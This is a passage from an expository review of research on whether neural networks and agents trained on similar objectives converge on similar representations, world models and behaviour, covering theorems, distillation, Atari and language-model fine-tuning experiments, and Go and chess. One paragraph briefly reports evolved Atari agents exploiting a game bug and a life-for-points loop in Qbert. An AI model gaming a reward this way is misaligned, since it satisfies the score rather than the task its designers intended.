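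If the arrows are lengthened without moving the embeddings, the probability of every incorrect label relative to the correct one shrinks exponentially with *ρ*. Both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. In a simulation, increasing *ρ* from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

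If each input has one correct label, the cross-entropy loss of both models also approaches its minimum of zero. Two networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss without having similar representations. The exact theorem doesn't rule this out, because a softmax model with finite weights never reaches a loss of exactly zero.

Trained networks can also end up with permuted clusters. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks and cars were always neighbours, but the truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one training run and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55.

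This is not an example of the theorem, however, because the two networks' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The embedding also has only two dimensions, which leaves few neighbouring positions for the ten clusters and probably makes permutations more likely than in a larger embedding.

### Measuring closeness differently

Since KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels, a measure that takes them into account should do better. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that rescales the two models' log-probabilities for nearly all labels, then measures how much the differences between the models vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most *ε*, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is their number of dimensions. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so for two-dimensional representations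 the bound is informative only when *ε* is below 0.25. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether larger networks are more similar to each other by this measure. They trained small networks to classify points on a plane by their angle from the centre, with 20 random starts for each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar output distributions and representations, and they varied less from one run to another. The objective was the same at every width, so the extra similarity must have come from how wider networks learn. But the task was very simple, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

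A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. A small logit distance guarantees that the representations are close to linear transformations of each other. It also guarantees a small KL divergence, but a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no label's probability falls below some minimum *τ*. In that case, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log *τ*)²/*τ* times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of more than 20,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

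They tested the difference by *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised KL divergence and others minimised the difference in logits. Both objectives reach zero only when the student copies the teacher exactly, so they have the same perfect solution. On a synthetic task, both groups matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students trained on KL divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logits.

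In a test with bird images, the KL-trained students were better at naming the birds than the logit-trained students, but they kept less of the teacher's information about attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could read these attributes from the teacher's embedding, but it could recover them from the KL-trained students' embeddings only slightly more often than by chance. It did much better with the logit-trained students' embeddings.

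On both of these tasks, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it directly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each kind of training worked, as well as how tightly each objective constrains the representation. Even so, the KL-trained students' failure to converge is striking, because they had a teacher to copy and, in these two tests, the same architecture as the teacher.

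### What training adds to the objective

Minimising squared error in a two-layer linear network determines the outputs on the training data but very little about the hidden layer. In a diverse softmax model, exactly matching a given set of probabilities determines the last representation up to a linear transformation, but reaching a nearly perfect cross-entropy loss does not. If networks trained on these objectives nevertheless have similar representations, something besides the objective must be selecting among the solutions. A weight penalty does this explicitly. The starting weights and the training procedure also introduce inductive biases, even when the loss contains no penalty.

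Starting weights have a lasting effect in linear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* explains that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as *gradient flow*, never changes the difference between certain products of neighbouring layers' weights. In the two-layer example, this difference is *W*₂*ᵀW*₂ − *W*₁*W*₁*ᵀ*, and it remains close to zero if all the weights start close to zero. A perfect solution with a difference of exactly zero must have *W*₁*W*₁*ᵀ* = *I*, which means that *W*₁ only rotates or reflects its input, as in network A. The difference for network B is not zero, so gradient flow could reach it only from larger, suitably unbalanced starting weights. Small starting weights have much the same effect here as a weight penalty.

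The scale of the output matters in nonlinear networks too. The same review reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights changed a great deal and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the hidden weights barely moved from their random starting values, so the hidden layer learned almost nothing about the task. Very wide networks of this second kind could still resemble one another, because random differences average out over many units, but their similarity would come from their design rather than the objective.

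Ordinary training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which takes steps of finite size based on small random samples of the data. This approximately adds a penalty on the average squared size of the gradients, so SGD tends towards solutions where individual examples pull less strongly on the weights. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, work out the consequences for deep linear networks placed between fixed linear layers. Almost all the perfect solutions have representations that do not match between networks, but those with the smallest gradients all have the same representation, up to rotation and overall scale. This holds for every pair of hidden layers, even if the networks differ in depth, width, starting weights and the linear encoding of their inputs.

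*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which contains the original theorem, also reports an experiment that agrees with it. Two deep linear networks were trained separately on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels randomly transformed in a different way for each network. Their representations matched in every pair of layers.

Not every bias produces this match. Ziyin and Chuang show that gradient flow does not, because the networks keep traces of their different starting weights. Adding a weight penalty to gradient flow can make networks agree when they learn from identical data, but not when they receive the same data in different encodings. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that minimising the weights produces similarities that depend partly on the inputs. Even with SGD, the match depends on the targets. Ziyin and Chuang predict that it would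 fail if the two networks had to produce different linear encodings of the same answers, but they did not test this.

The proof applies only to linear networks and requires the remaining errors to be random noise unrelated to the inputs. It also identifies the solutions that SGD favours without proving that SGD always reaches them. Within those limits, it shows that networks can converge completely even when their objective barely constrains them, if they share a suitable inductive bias. Ziyin and Chuang do not settle whether learning algorithms other than SGD have a similar effect.

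## Do broader objectives leave fewer solutions?

Easy objectives, such as copying an input or sorting images into ten classes, may leave unusually many solutions. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed the *contravariance principle*, which holds that for networks of a given size, solutions to a hard task vary less than solutions to an easy one. Huh and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument when they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models are converging on one representation. Their *multitask hypothesis* is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

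Adding a task to an objective can remove solutions but can't add any. If *S*₁ is the set of networks that perform one task well enough and *S*₂ is the set that perform another well enough, the networks that perform both are in the overlap, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, which can't be larger than either set. The networks in the overlap aren't necessarily similar to each other.

### Fewer solutions can be less alike

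Suppose a toy organism has two genes, and designs 00, 01 and 11 can perform one task while 00, 10 and 11 can perform another. Two different solutions to either task alone differ in 1.33 genes on average. Requiring both tasks rules out the intermediate designs, 01 and 10, and leaves only 00 and 11, which differ in both genes.

Another limit is that adding tasks to an objective rules out solutions only if the new tasks need something that some existing solutions lack. If the small linear network that copies its input only has to report the first input, its hidden layer can discard the second. Adding the task of reporting the second input rules out solutions that discard it, because the hidden layer now has to keep both. Further linear tasks rule out nothing more, because any invertible hidden code already contains everything a linear output could need. Network A, with its codes at right angles,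 and network B, with its codes 45 degrees apart, would both remain solutions however many linear tasks were added.

The contravariance principle holds network size fixed because size also affects the number of solutions. A larger network can contain a smaller network's solution and use its spare units in many ways, so adding units enlarges the solution set. Because AI developers have usually broadened their models' training and enlarged the models at the same time, the argument from counting solutions doesn't show whether the set has shrunk overall.

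In practice, larger networks can still turn out more alike. Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on four tasks, including a memory task and one that involved tracking position from movement. The harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but had mixed effects on their behaviour. But larger networks reached less varied solutions, even though more solutions were available to them. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result with wide classifiers. This is probably because training reaches only a small part of the solution set, and larger networks reach the same part more consistently.

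*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding solutions that ordinary training misses. It trains a series of networks on the same task and penalises each new one if its activity can be linearly predicted from that of the earlier ones. The usual solutions stored information in stable or slowly changing patterns of activity. The alternatives stored it in patterns that changed continually, and some performed better in difficult conditions that training had not covered. The objective therefore allows very different solutions, and much of the usual similarity between networks on these tasks comes from the bias of training. But these were simple, classic laboratory tasks, and a defender of contravariance would expect such tasks to leave that much freedom.

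### When a hard task makes individual units match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map, plus a constant shift, converts one layer's activity into the other's. The layers are *strongly aligned* if their individual units also match, apart from order and scale.

The theorems depend on the bend in a nonlinear unit. A ReLU, a common type, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its output bends where the input crosses zero. Suppose one network has two units with inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂, and another has units with inputs *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. The layers are weakly aligned before the nonlinearity. After it, the first network's outputs bend where *z*₁ or *z*₂ is zero, and the second's bend where *z*₁ equals *z*₂ or −*z*₂. A linear map can't move these bends, so if two networks'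 next layers are also weakly aligned, and the networks use all their bends, their units must already match.

The number of units that must match depends on the task. Let *m* be the fewest units that a network of the given design can use in a layer and still reach a given loss, and let *d* be the layer's width. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units match. For a task that needs 80 units, that is at least 80% of a 100-unit layer but only 20% of a 400-unit layer. The guaranteed fraction therefore rises with task difficulty and falls with spare capacity, as the counting argument suggests.

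The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. A second assumes weak alignment at the final layer and shows, working backwards, that each earlier layer must be strongly aligned. It requires *minimal* networks, in which no unit duplicates or cancels what another does, and it can fail for certain exceptional weights, though randomly chosen weights would almost never be among them. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

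That conclusion depends heavily on the minimality condition. Training doesn't set weights at random, and ordinary networks may have many redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi reply that *m*/*d* is probably not tiny in large models, because adding capacity keeps improving their performance on new data. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, and they leave measuring the ratio to future work. Even if the units match, one network may have many more copies of a unit than another. The extra copies don't affect a linear map, but they can greatly change a similarity measure such as CKA.

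### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

A broad objective might allow many mechanisms but still require every successful system to have the same information. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early version of this argument in 1970. They interpreted their *good regulator theorem* as showing that the simplest system able to control something must be a model of it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

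Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, identify a more basic weakness in the theorem. Under its assumptions, the theorem shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, like that of a heater that is always on, which does not model the room.

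Richens and colleagues prove a more informative result about agents that can achieve many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed transition probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*). The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's *policy* is the rule that selects an action, given the goal and everything that has happened so far. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities.

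A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent with *failure rate* *δ* must have at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance of success on every goal up to depth *n*. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.02 must succeed at least 49% of the time.

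The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))],

where *P* is the true probability and *n* is greater than 1. The observer doesn't need to see inside the agent or watch the environment.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the observer wants to find this out from a robot's choices. The robot can succeed by first turning left, then pressing the button ten times and having the door open at most *k* times. Or it can first turn right, in which case the door must open more than *k* times. The first move commits the robot to one of these outcomes, so it works as a bet. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

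| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. A less competent robot's behavior leads to a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because at *k* = 6 the worse bet still has a 35% chance of success, more than half of 65%.

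Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for reaching the right state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The opening move adds another, so a goal with *N* attempts has depth 2*N* + 1. Depth 11 allows five attempts, and depth 201 allows 100. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with *δ* = 0.02, the bound is √(0.5/9.8), or about 0.23, at depth 11 and √(0.5/196), or about 0.05, at depth 201. An agent that can handle long sequences must therefore have a much better model than the very rough one that an agent limited to short sequences might have.

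Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same agent's error bound at depth 201 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. Two very capable agents could therefore differ greatly on which unlikely events are possible.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth *n*. The result may therefore hold for agents whose competence is somewhat uneven, though the test environment was very small.

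### Why immediate goals are not enough

An agent that pursues only immediate goals can be optimal without a world model. Suppose its goal is to open a door with its next action, and a red button is more likely to work than a blue one. Red is the best choice whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%, so the choice shows only which button is more likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices on such goals put no useful limit on any transition probability.

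Either-or goals with repeated attempts avoid this problem because the best choice depends on how often something happens. The theorem requires competence at only a fairly small family of these goals for each transition, not at every possible goal. This qualifies the idea that breadth forces convergence, since a thousand immediate goals may require less knowledge of the world than a few well-chosen long ones.

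Two agents that meet the theorem's conditions in the same environment must have nearly the same world model in this sense. If the estimate recovered from each agent is within 0.05 of the truth, the two estimates are within 0.1 of each other. The theorem doesn't require the agents to have been trained on the same reward, so the similarity comes from the environment and their general competence rather than from a common objective.

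The agents also don't need to work in the same way. One could store transition probabilities and use them to plan, while another could be an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. If their policies are identical, the observer will extract the same model from both. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The agents therefore converge in the information that can be recovered from their behaviour, but they can encode it through different mechanisms.

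### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The original theorem covers agents that never act at random and always see the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that may act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing.

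The error bound is also looser. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.02 and 100 attempts, it is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. But it still shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows, so a capable agent that randomises must still encode the probabilities. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For agents that don't randomise, the error with these simpler goals shrinks faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

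The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it appears, because the goals still refer to the true states. It therefore holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can make its opening bet and then wander at random. With no time limit, it will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may never be able to tell that it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of a partly hidden world an observer could recover if goals were limited in this way.

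*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states by using bets about future observations, such as whether the agent will see an open door after pressing the button twice. An agent whose average performance is close to the best possible must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds are not close to even. These bets show only whether a probability is above or below 50%, since the agent would make the same bet at 60% and at 90%. To estimate the probability itself, an observer has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

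Competence in a partly hidden world also requires memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it earlier saw someone lock or unlock. The door looks the same in both cases, but the robot should bet that it will open only if it saw someone unlock it. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must lose one of those bets. Nayebi uses this reasoning to prove that two agents' memories must correspond one to one if both agents perform almost perfectly on the same bets and remember only the distinctions those bets require.

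This result is closer to convergence in internal structure than that of Richens and colleagues, but the correspondence can be any reversible relabelling, so two memories could contain the same distinctions arranged completely differently. If agents also remember irrelevant details, their memories need not correspond one to one. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states when the difference doesn't matter for any of its goals.

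### Natural latents

The structure of the world might favour some internal variables over others, whatever a learning system's tasks. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that distant parts of a physical system usually affect each other only through a small amount of summary information, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. Many kinds of learning system would then discover the same summaries. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

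Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out when two predictors' internal variables, or *latents*, must be translatable into each other. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) considers predictors that assign the same probabilities to observations but may use different latents. A latent is *natural* for two parts of the data, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it satisfies *mediation* and *redundancy*. Mediation means that, given the latent, *X*₁ contains no further information about *X*₂. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent's value.

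For example, suppose a factory makes two types of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two batches of 100 flips of the same coin. Once you know the coin's type, seeing one batch doesn't help you predict the other, and you can infer the type from either batch almost with certainty. The type is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

Suppose one predictor has a latent *Λ* that satisfies mediation and another has a latent *Λ*′ that satisfies redundancy. *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine *Λ*′, but they have no information in common given *Λ*, so *Λ* must determine *Λ*′. If both latents are natural, the argument works in both directions, so each is a function of the other.

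The result also holds approximately. Let *H* be the uncertainty that remains about a variable, in bits, and *I* the information that two variables share. Then

*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *Λ*) + *H*(*Λ*′ | *X*₁) + *H*(*Λ*′ | *X*₂).

The terms on the right measure how far the latents fall short of mediation and redundancy. If all three are small, someone who knows *Λ* can nearly always work out *Λ*′. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

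The guarantee can disappear when there is less data. If each batch is a single flip, either flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin's type. The bound is then 0.94 bits, almost all of the one bit that the type contains. A predictor could use the first flip as its latent, with the rule that the second flip matches it 82% of the time. It would predict the two flips as well as a predictor that uses the coin's type, but nobody could reliably infer the type from its latent.

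The theorem assumes that both predictors have learned the same probabilities and that the data divides into suitable parts. Real systems learn from different data and make different errors, and even if a translation exists, it may be too complicated to compute. The hypothesis also requires that the world contain many natural latents and that learning systems use them. The theorem doesn't show this, and it doesn't identify which part of a neural network's activity, if any, is a natural latent. Familiar summaries such as temperature make the hypothesis plausible for some physical systems, but it is harder to judge for a concept such as fairness, because nobody knows what the separate parts of the data would be.

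### Minimal models of the same behaviour

Recent work on *transducers* addresses predictors that only nearly agree. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. Its *interface* is the probability of each output sequence given each action sequence. Different transducers can have the same interface. For example, a machine that alternates between outputting 0 and 1, but repeats its last output when it receives the action "stay", needs only two states. A four-state machine can do the same thing, and merging its duplicate states produces the two-state machine.

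Very different systems with the same interface have a common core if they can be reduced to the same minimal transducer. Whether they can depends on the kind of transducer. The hidden states of a *predictive* transducer contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs reveal. Its minimal version has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions, and *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that this version is unique apart from the names of the states. Minimal *linear* transducers, whose states are vectors, are unique up to an invertible linear map. Unrestricted transducers can have several minimal versions that cannot be reduced to one another.

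*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) gives a related result for a robot that adapts its internal states until nothing surprises it. Those states come to behave like the environment, but they match the environment's states one to one only if neither the robot nor the environment has redundant states. The robot can check whether its own states are redundant, but not whether the environment's are.

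*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers whose interfaces are similar but not identical. An *approximate homomorphism* is a map from one transducer's states to another's that nearly preserves what happens at each step. For unrestricted transducers, some interfaces have implementations with no such map to a common version, so allowing a small error does not restore uniqueness. For linear transducers, if an interface has a finite minimal version, every minimal transducer with a sufficiently similar interface has an approximate homomorphism to that version. The error is at most a constant times the difference between the interfaces. Predictive transducers have a similar guarantee under a stricter measure of similarity and some extra conditions.

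Softmax classifiers lacked this kind of stability in the results of Nielsen and colleagues, where very different representations could produce nearly equal outputs. But the constant depends on the interface and could be large, and the linear result covers only minimal models.

Machines that match closely at each step can also behave differently in the long run. A machine with a 0.1% chance of stopping at every step will almost certainly stop eventually, while an otherwise identical machine with no such chance will run forever. For unrestricted transducers, Cifuentes proves a guarantee only for measures that give less weight to the distant future. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before and the error per step is 0.001, the total difference is at most 0.1, on a scale that runs up to 9.

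To apply any of this to trained networks, we need evidence that they contain such structures. Experiments have found signs of predictive states in neural networks' hidden activity, which prompted Cifuentes's study. No experiment has yet found a minimal linear transducer in a neural network, but Cifuentes suspects that networks would favour these transducers because their hidden activity already consists of vectors.

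## Do different algorithms given the same reward act alike?

When an objective allows many solutions, the learning algorithm may determine which one a system reaches. Video games are convenient for testing this because researchers can give different algorithms the same score to maximise, the same view of the screen and nearly the same network.

The algorithms in these tests fall into a few families, described in a survey by Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A *value-based* algorithm estimates how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. A *policy-gradient* algorithm adjusts the policy directly, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An *evolution strategy* makes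 many copies of a network, adds random noise to their weights, tests them all, and moves the network's weights towards those of the best performers. It doesn't calculate gradients. A *genetic algorithm* instead copies the best networks into the next generation and adds new noise to the copies.

### The Atari Zoo

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) made the first broad comparison in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their collection of trained agents, the Atari Zoo, covers 55 Atari games and seven algorithms: two policy-gradient (A2C and IMPALA), three value-based (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X) and two evolutionary (an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm). The networks had the same design except near the output, where some algorithms need extra units. The researchers trained agents with five of the algorithms, using at least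 three random starts per game, and took the DQN and Rainbow agents from an earlier release.

In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, A2C and both evolutionary algorithms settled on the same poor strategy, but Ape-X did not. To compare them, the researchers recorded the console's memory, which contains the true state of the game, and plotted similar states close together. A2C and the evolution strategy visited much the same states, while Ape-X visited a different region. A2C learns by gradient descent, as Ape-X does, but here it behaved like the evolutionary algorithms, which also search directly for a policy.

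The researchers also measured how distinctive each algorithm's play was by training a separate network to identify the algorithm from a single frame. If two algorithms lead to the same situations, this classifier should confuse them. Its F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of its guesses for an algorithm that are right) with recall *R* (the share of that algorithm's frames it identifies) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Guessing at random among seven algorithms would score about 0.14. Across 13 games, the average score ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five other games. In Seaquest it was 0.88, and the classifier most often confused A2C and the two evolutionary algorithms with one another.

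High classifier scores are weaker evidence of different strategies than they seem. A better player sees later parts of a game, so the classifier may partly be detecting skill. The researchers also tested it on a fifth of the frames, apparently chosen at random, and don't report holding out whole training runs, so it could have learned the habits of individual agents. Cases where the classifier confuses two algorithms are more informative, because they are hard to explain unless the algorithms played alike.

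Agents that played similarly could have different networks. In Seaquest, the first-layer filters (the small grids of weights that scan the image) had visible structure in all the gradient-trained agents, and some resembled edge detectors. The evolved filters were less regular, even in games where the evolved agents scored competitively. Gradient-trained filters also gave more weight to the current frame than to the three before it, while evolved filters did not.

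### The best strategy and the easy one

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested two evolution strategies on eight Atari games, with three runs each. In the poor strategy they describe for Seaquest, the submarine dives to the bottom and fires left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, until it runs out of oxygen. In the racing game Enduro, most runs learned to stay in the middle of the road and accelerate, bouncing off any car in the way. Both behaviors are *local optima*, meaning that better strategies exist but no small change raises the score.

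Different algorithms may act alike because they have all found the best strategy or because they are all stuck at the same local optimum. If they have found the best strategy, a better algorithm or a longer run should end in the same place, since nothing beats it. Learners get stuck at an easy local optimum because it is close to where they all start and scores far more than random play. A learner that explores differently may then escape, as Ape-X did in Seaquest. Pong is a clearer case of convergence on the best strategy, at least in performance, because the maximum score is 21 and all three runs of one evolution strategy reached it. In most games nobody knows the best strategy, and agreement among several algorithms can't show which kind of convergence has occurred.

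Different runs of the same algorithm can also learn different behavior. In Qbert, the three runs of the simpler evolution strategy ended with average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The best run had found a bug that could give it close to a million points, but it triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games. Another agent learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the agent repeated this indefinitely.

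Of these games, Breakout provides the best evidence that very different algorithms can find the same good strategy. The best evolved agent made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, as the best reinforcement-learning agents do. But this was one run, and the same agent often lost quickly from slightly different starting conditions.

The objectives differed slightly even though the game score was the same. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, and some versions cap large rewards. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not cap them, and they suggest that this is why their Space Invaders agent concentrated on the valuable mother ship. Some of the difference in behaviour may therefore come from the objective rather than the search method.

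### Balancing a pole

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) used a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. Networks trained with a genetic algorithm and networks trained with gradient descent both kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 tests. The researchers then compared the networks' responses to 10,000 random states. The two distributions of actions had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.125, which means that the share of actions below any threshold differed by at most 12.5 percentage points. The networks usually agreed on whether to push left or right, so their strategies were broadly similar but differed in detail.

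They also combined the two methods. In each generation, gradient descent briefly trained every network, and the genetic algorithm selected parents by their scores after training. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before the training, so selection favoured networks that could learn the task, whether or not they could already do it. The resulting networks let the pole fall after about five steps, no better than untrained ones. Yet their distribution of actions was close to the genetic algorithm's (a distance of 0.043) and far from an untrained network's (0.41). Midler and Pan Vazquez see this as a sign of hidden learning, but the measure ignores whether a network takes each action in the right state.

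### Two ways to fine-tune a language model

Researchers can now make the same comparison in much larger networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. The usual alternative is GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

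Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, applied an evolution strategy and GRPO to one model with about four billion weights. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with the evolution strategy and to 74.5% with GRPO. The two methods changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and the evolution strategy's change was 87 times as large.

Most of that gap is noise. Many directions in the space of weights hardly affect the reward, and an evolution strategy changes the weights at random in those directions. Hoy and colleagues show that the squared length of the resulting change should be about *α*²*dT*/*N*, where *α* is the step size, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of noisy copies per step. With *α* = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the squared length should be 7,500, which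 makes the length about 87. The measured length was 87.3. After three more tasks, or 400 steps in all, the formula gives a length of 173, and the measured length was 173.0. Similar random drift might explain the irregular filters in the evolved Atari agents, though nobody seems to have tested this.

When the researchers moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, accuracy never dropped sharply, so the two solutions are more alike than their weights suggest. This is not strong evidence of convergence, because both methods began from the same trained model and may have stayed near it. The drift also did some harm. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO.

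The methods also differ in how many problems the trained model can solve given several attempts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both earn an average reward of 0.5. With 16 attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both, while the second will still solve only one. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO pushes models towards the second pattern. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy more than the evolution strategy did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons after training on school mathematics, it left models less likely than before training to find a correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy improved the averages for one, 16 and 32 attempts. Both methods used the same reward, which depended only on whether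 each answer was correct, so there was no penalty for narrowing the model's approach.

### People and machines at the same board

People and programs play Go by the same rules and with the same goal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalls that the program discovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that human players had worked out. This is unusually good evidence of independent convergence, because the program and human players learned in different ways and neither copied the other.

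AlphaGo Zero later found variations that people did not know, and some of these replaced the old joseki in professional play. At least some of the shared sequences were therefore good but not the best available. Human players had used them for a long time before the program learned them and then moved on from them during training.

Since then, similarity between human and machine play has been much less informative. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension on a board from the network of dependencies between groups of stones and contested areas. Today's professionals, who study with AI, play with about as much tension as KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Professionals played with less tension before such programs existed. Human play has become more like machine play because people learned from the machines, which is shared ancestry in the sense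 used here.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares recorded human games with three training runs of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. Early human players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the range of openings widened over the centuries. AlphaZero started by giving every opening move equal weight, even the bad ones, and then narrowed its choices. Two learners can thus approach the same few good moves by either widening or narrowing their choices.

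AlphaZero's preferences also depend on the rules, which suggests that they don't come from the algorithm alone. In ordinary chess, it strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, a reply to a common opening. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that when the researchers removed castling and left the algorithm unchanged, AlphaZero's choices after the same first move spread over many more lines.

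### When language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies all learn mainly by predicting text, so they have nearly the same objective. They often give the same answers to test questions, but two accurate models will agree whenever both are right, so comparing their mistakes is a better test of whether they act alike.

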